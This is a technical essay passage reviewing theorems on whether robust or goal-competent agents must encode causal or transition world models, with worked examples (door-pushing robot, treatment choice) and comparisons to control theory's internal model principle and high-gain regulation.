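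The argument is correct, but few agents could meet the premise without being told what the shift is. In the warm-room example, an agent that knew nothing about the windows would have to make the same guess for every value of $q$. If it always guessed "warm", its regret would be 1 when the windows were always open. The theorem therefore covers agents that aren't told the shift only if they can infer it from what they observe. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that infers the shift by keeping a joint belief about the state of the environment and the shift that has occurred. However, its designers give it a causal model from the start, so it shows that such a model is useful but not that it is necessary.

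The researcher also needs a description of every shift, which requires a list of the environment's variables, including the hidden ones, before the procedure begins. The procedure finds out how these variables affect each other, but it can't discover a variable missing from the list.

The family of shifts is also very large. A binary variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, force it to 0 or force it to 1. An environment with 20 binary variables therefore has $4^{20}$ combinations, about a trillion, before counting mixtures. The theorem requires low regret for all of them. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this and expect that robustness to a smaller family would still reveal some of the causal model. That seems likely, since the valve example needed only a few kinds of intervention. But anyone who relies on a smaller family has to show which parts of the model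 it determines.

The restriction to "almost all environments" is milder. It excludes environments in which a cause has no effect on the expected score because of an exact coincidence. In Richens and Everitt's example, $X$ controls how widely $Y$ varies but not its average, and the score is the decision plus $Y$. Changing $X$ then never changes which decision is best, so one can't learn anything about $X$ from the agent's policy. If one draws the probabilities and scores from any smooth distribution, the chance of such a coincidence is zero. But people design games and software, often with exact symmetries and probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so one would have to check the theorem's conclusion for each of them. Near-coincidences are more common and cause a similar problem, because an agent with a small permitted regret can ignore any variable that hardly affects its score.

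Finally, the theorem doesn't show that training can produce an agent that meets its premises. If developers train only on records of $X$ and $Y$ and add no further assumptions, no learning algorithm can tell whether the valve affects the room, so none can guarantee low regret after someone forces the valve. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new environments involves a hidden problem of causal discovery, so impossibility results for causal discovery also apply to adaptation. When an AI system fails after a shift, the theorem offers a possible explanation, but it can't show that the system had a causal model.

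### Decisions that affect the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of control and reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected they could remove it, since it mainly simplified their proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents that adapt to shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions change the environment. It also shows how to apply the result to sequential tasks with partial observation.

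A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), lists what the researcher must know in advance: the scoring rule, which variables the decision directly affects, and the probability of each of their values given their causes. In one example, an AI system knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and turns a sprinkler on or off. Its score goes up if the grass is wet and down if it uses the sprinkler. The required knowledge includes this scoring rule and the chance that the grass is wet with and without the sprinkler. The system's behaviour then reveals facts such as how likely rain is in each month.

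The researcher therefore supplies the direct effects of the agent's own actions, which leaves much the same gap as in the linear internal model principle. In the sprinkler example, the weather is like the exosystem, and the sprinkler's effect on the grass is part of the plant.

*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a shorter, early workshop version, also assumes that the agent's decisions are optimal under every shift. In it, Ceriscioli and Mohan write that they are working on an extension to policies with some regret.

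They also consider environments with several agents. If the researcher fixes the policies of all but one agent, the other agents become part of the environment. If the remaining agent is robust, its behaviour under shifts can then reveal the causal model, which the researcher can use to work out good policies for the other agents.

Feedback can still make the theorem inapplicable by removing domain dependence. In the heated room, for example, if the score depends only on the final error and only the heater's strength can change, the integrator is the best policy under every shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that an agent doesn't need a causal model to be robust in cases like this.

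### An agent observed in one environment

The causal-model theorem requires observations of an agent's decisions under a vast number of shifts. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour in one environment. They assume that a world model guides the agent's decisions and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its training environment. From these assumptions, they work out which decisions the observer can rule out after a shift.

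In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the training environment, treatment 1 leads to a good outcome for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The developers then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level.

Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree exactly about the training environment. They disagree about the new patients:

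| | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, one model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, the other model | 80% | 40% |

A system guided by one model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and a system guided by the other would choose treatment 0. Their behaviour during training would not distinguish them. Both systems are competent in training and have a causal model, but at most one of the models is right about the new patients.

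The observer can do better if the shift creates conditions that were already common in training. In the example, only 40% of the training patients had healthy blood pressure. Suppose instead that 90% did, and that among all patients, 70% had healthy blood pressure and a good outcome under treatment 1, while 30% had both under treatment 0. Fixing blood pressure changes nothing for the 90%. Even if it made treatment 0 succeed and treatment 1 fail for all of the remaining 10%, treatment 0 would succeed for only 40% of patients, compared with 70% for treatment 1. The observer can therefore be sure that the system will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind, and show that whenever it fails for a decision, some model consistent with the training data makes that decision optimal.

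## Success at many goals and transition models

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They prove that if an agent does well enough at every goal in a large family, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. These probabilities include the effects of the agent's own actions. The linear internal model principle leaves those effects out, and Ceriscioli and Mohan's procedure takes them as given.

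### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent can reach any state from any other, and it observes the full state.

The simplest goals are to reach some state, or to take some action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these simple goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* is the length of the list. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either attempt to repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. Which option is better depends on how likely the repair is to fail and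 how hard engineers are to find.

Given the history so far and the goal, the agent's policy always returns the same action. The policy has a failure rate of $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every composite goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy would deal with the faulty machine 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time.

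For any such policy with $n > 1$, the theorem gives an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Even with a high failure rate, the error can be as small as one likes if $n$ is large enough.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

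Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. The door swings shut again afterwards, and the robot can always get back to it. A researcher who doesn't know the figure of 0.3 gives the robot a composite goal with two options:

- turn left first, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most $k$ times;
- turn right first, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

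The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first move is a bet on the number of successes. If $k$ is 14, "more than 14" has a 55% chance and "at most 14" has 45%. If $k$ is 15, "at most 15" is the better option, with 57%. The best policy therefore turns right for every $k$ up to 14 and left from 15 onwards. The researcher divides the switching point by the number of tries and gets $15/50 = 0.3$. (A version of the method for reliable agents subtracts half a try first, which gives 0.29.)

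The robot's first move reveals its answer, so the researcher doesn't have to watch it push the door. The threshold $k$ corresponds to the ticket price in the weather example. With one try, the only informative bet is whether the door will open, and the robot's answer shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. More tries allow more thresholds. The number of successes in $n$ tries typically varies by an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$, so the uncertainty as a fraction of $n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

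An imperfect robot may choose the worse option if its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the better option's. With a failure rate of $\delta = 0.5$, the robot in the example could switch as early as $k = 14$ or as late as $k = 16$, so the estimate would still be between 0.28 and 0.32.

Rare events are harder to estimate. If a push opened the door only once in a thousand tries, "at most 0" would be the better bet over 50 pushes, and the estimate would be zero. The error is small in absolute terms, but the recovered model would treat a possible event as impossible. Agents with a limited depth or a non-zero failure rate don't need to know about such events.

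The 50-push goal has a depth of 101, because each try counts as two sub-goals (the push and its result) and the first move adds one. For each transition, the researcher needs at most 51 such questions, or about six if each one halves the remaining range. About 12,000 questions, six for each of the 2,000 transitions in the 20-state environment mentioned earlier, would recover the whole model from a consistent agent. The theorem assumes success at every goal of the given depth, but the proof uses only these either-or goals.

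### Immediate goals and single rewards

The bound gives no information about agents that can handle only goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that such agents need no transition model, at least if every goal concerns the next state. A policy can be optimal for all of these goals without limiting the value of any single transition probability.

Suppose the robot needs the door open at the next step and chooses to push rather than wait. That choice is optimal if pushing works 30% of the time and waiting never does, but also if pushing works 90% of the time and waiting 10%. The proof covers every other case by considering environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in those environments, whatever the probabilities are, so no set of choices can rule out any value of the probabilities.

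We can still infer from the policy that pushing is at least as likely to open the door as waiting. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information such comparisons provide in total when an agent maximizes one reward over time. They assume that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely before the optimal policy is known. In an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning the optimal policy then provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

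The proof relies on a symmetry. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, the optimal policy changes to match, so each of the $m^n$ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Almost every environment has just one optimal policy, so learning that policy narrows the set of possible environments by a factor of $m^n$.

With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while the transition model has 1,900 independent probabilities. So an agent that is perfect at one task can leave its environment almost entirely undetermined. Writing the policy down as a table of 20 actions takes exactly the same number of bits, but Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside an agent. Their symmetry fails for an observer with prior knowledge. Someone who already expects pushing to open doors more often than waiting does will learn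 less from seeing the robot push.

### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in the 20-state environment, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600.

The experiments measured the greatest goal depth at which each agent's average regret stayed at or below 0.04. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this depth, as the theorem's bound does, even though the agents failed completely on some goals. With 500 steps of experience, the average error was 0.17 for goals of depth 10 and 0.155 for the deepest goals. With 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10 and levelled off at 0.031 for deeper goals.

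That last figure is about what one would expect from the agent's own data. Over 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If a result's true probability is 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, and using longer goals can't reveal more than the agent learned from those tries.

These agents were model-based: each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The researchers therefore knew in advance that the agents had models. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices, and the experiment fairly tests how well it recovers a model from them. But it doesn't test the more interesting claim that an agent designed without a model would turn out to have one.

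The experiment also used simpler goals than the proof. In the theorem's formal language, the 50-push question has to list every possible sequence of successful and failed pushes, about a quadrillion in all. The simpler goals offer two sequences, such as 50 failed pushes or $k$ successful pushes in a row. With a true probability of 0.3, the best policy bets on the successes up to $k = 14$ and on the failures from $k = 15$, which gives an estimate of 0.297. Santiago Cifuentes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals with only two sequences are enough to recover the model. The error falls as $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original bound.

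Simpler goals have a serious drawback, though, because near the switching point even the better of these two bets succeeds less than once in 20 million attempts. In an artificial environment, one can calculate the agent's regret from the known probabilities, but nobody could measure it by counting successes. A training process that rewarded only success would almost never reward either choice. The 50-push question avoids this problem because its better option always succeeds at least half the time.

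### Average regret and randomized policies

The original theorem assumes a limit on the failure rate for every goal and a policy that never randomizes. Nayebi and Cifuentes both allow policies that randomize, and Nayebi also replaces the limit on the failure rate with a limit on average regret. They interpret the agent's choices differently, and the differences show what each assumption is for.

With the 50-push question, Richens and colleagues look for the first $k$ at which the robot bets on "at most $k$". Cifuentes looks for the last $k$ at which the robot is at least as likely to bet on "more than $k$". Nayebi adds up the robot's probabilities of betting on "more than $k$" over all 51 thresholds, subtracts one half, and divides by 50. If the true probability is 0.3, the three methods give these estimates:

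| Robot's behaviour | First switch | Last switch | Sum over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the better bet | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Makes the worse bet only at $k = 2$ | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Makes the worse bet only at $k = 40$ | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Makes the better bet 90% of the time at every $k$ | Undefined | 0.28 | 0.33 |

A single bad answer can ruin the result of either method that looks for a switch, so their guarantees need a limit on regret for every goal. One bad answer out of 51 has little effect on the sum, so Nayebi's guarantee needs a limit only on average regret.

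The sum is less accurate for the robot that errs at random. The robot's average regret is about 0.09, and as the number of pushes grows, the estimate tends to 0.34 instead of 0.3. Nayebi's bound accounts for this kind of error with a term proportional to the average regret, which longer goals don't reduce. The bounds of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes rest on stronger assumptions, so they shrink to zero as the goals get longer.

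Cifuentes's result requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that decided every bet with a fair coin would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about its environment. Cifuentes finds it natural that randomized agents with failure rates below one half reveal their environment less accurately, and compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a simple randomized method needs less number theory than the efficient deterministic algorithm.

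No matter how well an agent does on goals like these, some facts about its environment remain undetermined. Suppose the door is open after half of all pushes and after half of all waits. A gust of wind might determine whether it opens, regardless of what the robot does. Or pushing might open the door exactly when waiting would not. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but if the robot pushed and the door opened, the door would also have opened had the robot waited in the first case, but not in the second. Nayebi uses an example with this structure to show that even a perfect transition model is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions.

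### Partial observation

Cifuentes extends the randomized version of the theorem to agents that don't see the whole state. The extension covers even a blind robot, which receives the same observation everywhere. If the robot succeeds at enough goals, its policy still determines how often a push opens the door.

The result holds because the goals refer to hidden states and have no time limit, so a robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as necessary. It can do this without knowing anything about its environment, and it may never notice that it has achieved the goal. Only its first move, a bet on the probability, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is "somewhat counterintuitive" and suggests that a penalty for taking longer might make it false. If the goals referred only to observations, the blind robot could be optimal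 while knowing nothing about the door. Which transitions one could recover in that case is an open problem.

Nayebi defines success by observations. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, and the agent bets on whether the observations will fall in that set. Low average regret implies that the agent rarely makes the wrong bet when one side is clearly more likely. But simple bets don't reveal the probabilities. The best bet is the same whether a car will slow down with probability 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments that have different probabilities but the same best answer to every simple bet.

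The remedy is again to vary a price. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The best policy prefers the test to six of them if the car slows down with probability 0.6, and to nine of them if the probability is 0.9. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of such estimates is at most

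$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this allows a typical error of 0.15, so useful estimates require very low regret.

This method recovers the agent's predictions one test at a time, but recovering how they change requires a further assumption. The assumption is that the probabilities of some fixed list of tests sum up everything relevant about the past, and that a fixed matrix for each action and observation gives the probabilities one step later. If the agent's average regret is also low enough, threshold bets on the listed tests and on slightly longer ones approximately determine all of these matrices. Nayebi expects the assumption to hold in restricted settings that one can reset and repeat.

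Of all the results about goals, this one is closest to the internal model principle, because the matrices are a law of motion, like the exosystem's matrix $S$. But Francis and Wonham show that part of the controller's memory obeys the law, whereas in Nayebi's result, a researcher computes it from an agent's bets.

### What memory must separate

Nayebi's theorem about memory, in contrast, does concern the inside of the agent. The general version of the earlier example with two drives draws pairs of histories that end with the same observation, together with a test. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories although the test calls for opposite bets, each of which would win with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. The average regret is then at least

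$$q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

An agent with lower regret than this must have a memory that separates more of the pairs. The argument doesn't require questions about thresholds or a procedure for recovering a model.

For example, suppose a car sometimes tows a trailer, and its driving policy has no sensor that detects it. If the trailer often reverses the right bet about whether the car will slow down, a policy with low regret must remember something that depends on the trailer. Nayebi describes such lasting variables as regime trackers and compares them to emotions, which influence many decisions at once, but does not claim that the agent feels anything.

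The theorem doesn't limit what else the memory may contain, so a complete recording of past observations would satisfy it. For tests that fall into distinct groups, Nayebi also derives what he calls "informational modularity", but the bound only requires the memory to make the distinctions that each group needs, which a single undivided memory could do. As in Wentworth's repaired theorem, ruling out the extra content requires assuming that the memory is minimal. Under that assumption, Nayebi shows that different agents' memories must agree on the distinctions that matter for their decisions.

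### Agents with limited abilities

Most agents are competent in only part of their environment, so we shouldn't expect them to have a complete transition model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents which achieve a set of intentions expressed in language must have a predictive model of part of the world. An intention here describes what should happen when the agent takes an action, such as picking up a block. The action is an *affordance* in a given state if what actually happens is close enough to that description. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when a robot's hand is beside the block, but not when the hand is across the room. The partial model covers the pairs of states and actions where the action is an affordance.

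In their robotics experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues used a large language model to identify affordances and predict the results of actions. A planner that considered only the affordances had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than one with a full model. However, when the list of affordances was wrong and search time was short, the planner failed badly even with a perfect simulator. These experiments show that a partial model can be sufficient, and even more useful than a full one, but the claim that a partial model is necessary rests on the proof.

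### Recoverable models and used models

One objection to the original theorem is that its goals directly test whether the agent knows certain probabilities. The robot uses its first move to answer whether the chance of opening is above or below a given value, so an agent that succeeds at all such goals must know the probabilities almost by definition. Harwood and colleagues complain that this class of goals "feels unnatural".

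Richens and colleagues reply that the goals in the proof are only one convenient set, and that many other sets of simple tasks would probably give the same result. Ordinary decisions also involve comparing probabilities, but when the maintenance robot chooses between a repair and an engineer, its choice yields only a single inequality between two complicated probabilities. The theorem gets precise values only because the threshold varies while everything else stays the same, and ordinary work seldom provides such a series of choices.

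The more important objection is that a model can be recovered from an agent that doesn't use one, like the table that buys tickets on the next day's weather. An agent for the 20-state environment could consist of two tables. The first has 102,000 entries and gives which way to turn for every transition and threshold. The second has 400 entries and gives an action for getting from each state towards each other state. This agent does as well as possible on all the goals that the proof uses. The researcher's method would recover an accurate model from it, although neither table contains a probability.

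Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They offer several replies of varying strength.

The theorem implies that agents that succeed at enough long goals can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, even if they are trained without explicit models. Many researchers have hoped that they could, and Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, since the world can serve as its own model. But whatever process filled in the 102,000 entries must have had enough information to estimate all the transition probabilities. If these are too hard to learn in some environment, then so is the policy, whether or not the finished agent uses a model.

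They also point out that the recovery method is the same for every agent and environment, and that its only input is the policy. This answers Thobani's worry about the radioactive rock, where the observer supplied the law of the waves. A researcher who questions the robot about the door doesn't need to know beforehand how often it opens, so the information must come from the robot.

Another reply is to compare the method with *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers in that field often look for a world model by training a second, smaller network, called a probe, to predict the state of the world from the first network's activations, the values it computes while processing an input. If the probe succeeds, some of the knowledge might be in the probe rather than in the first network. Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity. They argue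 that any model encoded in the policy must also be encoded in the activations, because the activations determine the policy.

This is true only of the activations on all the questions together. To answer one question, the network only has to produce "left" or "right", so someone who examined its activations during that answer might find the result of a single comparison and no probability.

Limited capacity is a better reason to expect something like a probability inside a trained network. In the first table, the 51 entries for the door are "right" up to $k = 14$ and "left" from $k = 15$ onwards. The switching point can replace all of them, and dividing it by 50 gives the transition probability. A network too small to hold the whole table would save a lot of space by storing that number and comparing it with $k$. The theorem doesn't assume limited size, but this argument suggests that a compact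 agent with these abilities would have to store something close to a transition model.

Interpretability researchers can check this by altering a representation inside the network and seeing whether its behaviour changes as it would if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because requiring consistent behaviour after such changes nearly assumes that the agent has a causal model. That criticism would be fair for a proof that assumed the consistency, but an experiment can test for it and find it missing. If a network stores and uses the door's probability, changing the stored value from 0.3 to 0.6 should move the switching point from 15 to 30 and alter every other plan that depends on the door, whereas changing one entry in the agent made of tables would alter only one answer.

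## Exact and approximate success

The internal model principle assumes that the error shrinks to exactly zero. Trained policies rarely achieve this, so a version of the principle for AI would have to allow small errors. In control theory, the principle fails once such errors are allowed, because a controller that may leave some error, however small, can often do without an internal model. The theorems about AI agents are much more robust to error.

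### Small errors without a model

Suppose the output $x$ of a plant should be zero and obeys

$$\dot x = -x + u + d,$$

where $d$ is a constant disturbance and time is in minutes. If the controller does nothing, $x$ settles at $d$. Under the rule $u = -kx$, which engineers call proportional feedback with gain $k$, it settles at $d/(1+k)$. A gain of 9 leaves 10% of the disturbance and a gain of 99 leaves 1%. The loop is stable for every positive $k$, so some gain meets any tolerance above zero. This controller only multiplies its input by a fixed number. It has no memory, and therefore no part that could evolve by the exosystem's law.

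With a gain of 99, the same rule eventually keeps the error below 1% of the disturbance's largest value, whether the disturbance is constant, a sine wave or irregular. Someone who examined the controller therefore couldn't tell which of these it had to cancel.

The same method works for many nonlinear plants. For periodic disturbances and plants with stable hidden dynamics, Astolfi, Praly and Marconi note in *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems* (2021) that a large enough gain achieves any desired accuracy. Control theorists call it *practical regulation* when tuning the controller can make the eventual error as small as necessary. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (2019) describes such approaches as giving up exact convergence for robustness and feasibility.

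A weaker requirement does survive. In the frequency-domain argument, feedback multiplies the error at frequency $\omega$ by $1/(1+PK)$, where $PK$ is the loop gain. To reduce the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its uncontrolled size, the loop must satisfy

$$|P(i\omega)K(i\omega)| \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1$$

at every frequency that the exosystem generates. For an error of 1%, the loop gain must be at least 99. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the required gain becomes infinite, which is the condition that forces an internal model. For any larger $\varepsilon$, a controller can meet the requirement with a high gain at all low frequencies, including many that the exosystem never uses.

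The abstract version of the principle doesn't cover proportional feedback, even if its target states include every state with an error below 1%. Baltieri and colleagues assume that a settled controller's current state determines its next one, and proportional feedback violates this assumption. If the disturbance is a sine wave, the controller's output passes through the same value while rising and while falling, but the value that follows is different in each case.

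### What high gain costs

High gain has no drawbacks in this idealized plant, but it does in real ones. Astolfi and colleagues consider plain high-gain feedback unsuited to practical applications because it amplifies fast measurement noise. In the example, if the sensor's reading jitters rapidly by 0.1, the output of a controller with a gain of 99 jitters by almost 10.

Delay is often a more severe limit. If each measurement arrives two minutes late, proportional feedback becomes unstable when $k$ exceeds about 1.5, so it can't reduce the error below about 40% of the disturbance. The integrator $\dot u = -0.25\,x$ is stable with delays of up to about five and a half minutes, and it removes the error completely. It tolerates the delay because it reacts slowly. Even without delay, a sudden disturbance pushes the output to 74% of $d$ before the integrator compensates, and the error takes about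 15 minutes to fall below 1%.

*Bode's sensitivity integral*, a classical result in control theory, expresses the general trade-off:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln\left|\frac{1}{1+P(i\omega)K(i\omega)}\right| d\omega = 0 .$$

Bode's sensitivity integral adds up, over all frequencies, the logarithm of the factor by which feedback scales the error. The integral is zero for a stable loop if neither the plant nor the controller is unstable by itself and the loop gain falls at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. The lags of real sensors and actuators usually ensure the second condition. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks the error and positive where feedback enlarges it, so any improvement at some frequencies makes the error worse at others.

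For example, suppose a loop can respond only to frequencies up to 10 radians per minute. If it reduces errors to 1% at all frequencies from 0 to 5, it must multiply errors by about 100, on average, between 5 and 10. If it reduces them to 1% only from 0 to 1, it must multiply errors by about 1.7, on average, between 1 and 10.

An exact internal model has infinite gain at only one frequency, so it increases errors at other frequencies much less. If the error factor falls linearly to zero over 0.05 radians per minute on either side of that frequency, errors elsewhere grow by only about 1%. But the narrower this dip in the error factor is, the longer the system takes to remove a new disturbance.

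A controller with limited bandwidth therefore has good reason to concentrate its gain at the exosystem's frequencies. To do this, it needs a memory that nearly follows the exosystem's law. With the two-minute delay, for instance, the leaky integrator

$$\dot u = -0.0025\,u - 0.25\,x$$

is stable and leaves about 1% of a constant disturbance. If its input stays at zero, its memory takes more than four and a half hours to fall by half. It is an approximate copy of the law $\dot d = 0$. This example doesn't prove that every adequate controller has such a memory, since there are other ways to shape the gain. But it suggests that a theorem about approximate regulation would need to limit the controller's speed as well as its error.

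Astolfi and colleagues show that enlarging the internal model can reduce the error without raising the gain. To proportional feedback they add an integrator and $n$ oscillators, whose frequencies are multiples of the disturbance's basic frequency. The typical error over a cycle is at most a constant divided by $n+1$, and the gain doesn't have to rise as $n$ grows. Exact regulation of their nonlinear plants would take infinitely many oscillators, so it isn't achievable in practice with this design.

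They also simulated controllers whose oscillators had the wrong frequency. Even when the basic frequency was wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the error was smaller than with proportional feedback of the same gain, but adding more oscillators no longer helped. The integrator may account for much of the improvement over proportional feedback, because it removes the constant part of the error whatever the oscillators' frequency.

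### Inexact internal models

High gain can also reduce the error caused by a faulty internal model. *Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* (2021) simulates a plant for which a linear internal model with five state variables is exactly right, and the error vanishes. An extra term in the plant then changes the signal the controller has to reproduce, so no linear system of that size can generate it. The error no longer vanishes, but it shrinks as the gain rises from 5 to 8 and then to 10.

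Other controllers estimate their internal model from data while they run. *"Class-Type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2018) presents a design in which the remaining regulation error is directly related to the error of the estimated model. One would want a gradual relationship like this for AI, but this one holds within a design that includes a model from the start. It doesn't imply that every controller with a small error has an accurate model, and proportional feedback is a counterexample.

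An internal model can also guarantee that certain frequencies are absent from the error without guaranteeing that the error is small. Bin and colleagues study nonlinear plants whose controllers contain linear oscillators. They show that if the loop stays stable and settles into a regular cycle of the expected period, the error contains none of the oscillators' frequencies, even after small nonlinear changes to the plant. The error at other frequencies can be any size. When the integrator in the heated room had to follow a daily cycle, for instance, its average error was zero, but the temperature was still off by up to 0.66 degrees.

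So a controller can have a small error without an internal model, or a considerable error despite having one. If an outside signal contains several frequencies, proportional feedback leaves some of each in the error. A frequency that is missing from the error, and stays missing when the plant changes slightly, is therefore much better evidence of an internal model than a low total error. Measurement can't establish that a frequency is completely absent, but a sharp dip in the error at that frequency would suggest that the controller has at least an approximate model of it.

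### The goal theorem in numbers

The theorem of Richens and colleagues about success at many goals allows for failure from the start. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, its bound allows these errors in a recovered transition probability:

| Goal depth | True probability 0.5 | True probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.047 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.0067 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.0021 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.00067 |

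At depth 2 the bound is useless, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5 anyway. By depth 51 it is informative, and the allowed error halves each time the depth roughly quadruples. A higher failure rate only weakens the conclusion. At depth 501, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success still has a policy that determines a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. In the control example, by contrast, the controller needs an integrator to eliminate error completely, but needs no memory at all if an error of 1% is allowed.

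The last column of the table shows that the bound is less informative for rare events. At depth 501, the allowed error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about twice the probability itself, so the bound doesn't exclude an estimate of zero. The best bet over the 250 tries at that depth is still "at most 0 times", as with the door that opens once in a thousand pushes. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could keep making this bet up to 746 tries, or a depth of almost 1,500. For the bound to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the depth must be about 220 for a probability of 0.5 and about 220,000 for a probability of 0.001.

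These figures describe the recovered model, and the agent may know more than that model contains. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate the knowledge of an agent that has a good model but makes mistakes in planning. Examining the agent's internals might then reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its choices.

Other goals that the theorem covers can also reveal more about rare events, because the failure rate is relative to the best possible chance. Suppose a lift jams on one ride in a thousand, and the robot from the earlier example, whose door opens on 30% of pushes, has a choice of two options:

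- turn left, then take the lift once and have it jam;
- turn right, then push the door six times and have it open every time.

The chance of six openings in a row is 0.00073, so the robot should choose the lift. A robot that treated jams as impossible would choose the door and achieve only 73% of the best chance, which is less than a failure rate of 0.1 allows. If only five openings were needed, the robot should choose the door. A robot that meets the theorem's assumption for all goals of this depth must therefore have a rough estimate of how often the lift jams.

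But training would hardly enforce this. The two options differ by less than 0.0003 in their chance of success, and a tester would need about 100,000 attempts at each to tell reliably which is better. If regret is the difference between the two chances, as in the causal-model theorem, instead of their ratio, even a very strict limit on regret permits the wrong choice. A policy can perform well on almost any test of ordinary success without modelling rare events. Rare events matter only if the tests make them frequent or attach a large penalty to them.

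### One small error and many comparisons

Allowing small errors affects the two kinds of theorem differently because their criteria for success differ. A regulator has to keep one quantity small. It can do this through feedback, without information about the source of the disturbance, because the error itself shows which way to push. If an error of 1% is acceptable, the regulator can wait until a small error appears and then react strongly to it.

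The goal theorem requires the agent to make many separate comparisons before it sees any results, and no single response works for all of them. If the agent may sometimes fail, each switching point becomes less precise but still exists, so the recovered probability has a bounded error.

A control task can have the same property if it sometimes deprives the controller of feedback. Suppose the disturbance to the plant in the first example is a sine wave with a period of 24 hours. The sensor may fail at any moment for a whole day, during which the error must stay below 10% of the disturbance's size. Proportional feedback then fails at any gain. Its output drops to zero without a reading, and if it holds the last reading instead, the output is soon wrong because the disturbance keeps changing.

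To succeed, a controller must generate the right signal by itself for a day. An oscillator can do this if it starts in step with the disturbance and its period is right to within about 23 minutes. If the sensor can fail for ten days, the period must be right to within about 2.3 minutes. The controller could also play back a recording of the previous day's output. This resembles repetitive control, which uses a delay to generate periodic signals, as Astolfi and colleagues explain. But the playback must also repeat with the right period, so it too is a copy of the disturbance's law.

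The tolerance in this task limits how inaccurate the copy can be. Longer failures require a more accurate copy, much as deeper goals do in the theorem about agents.

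## Policies trained on randomized simulators

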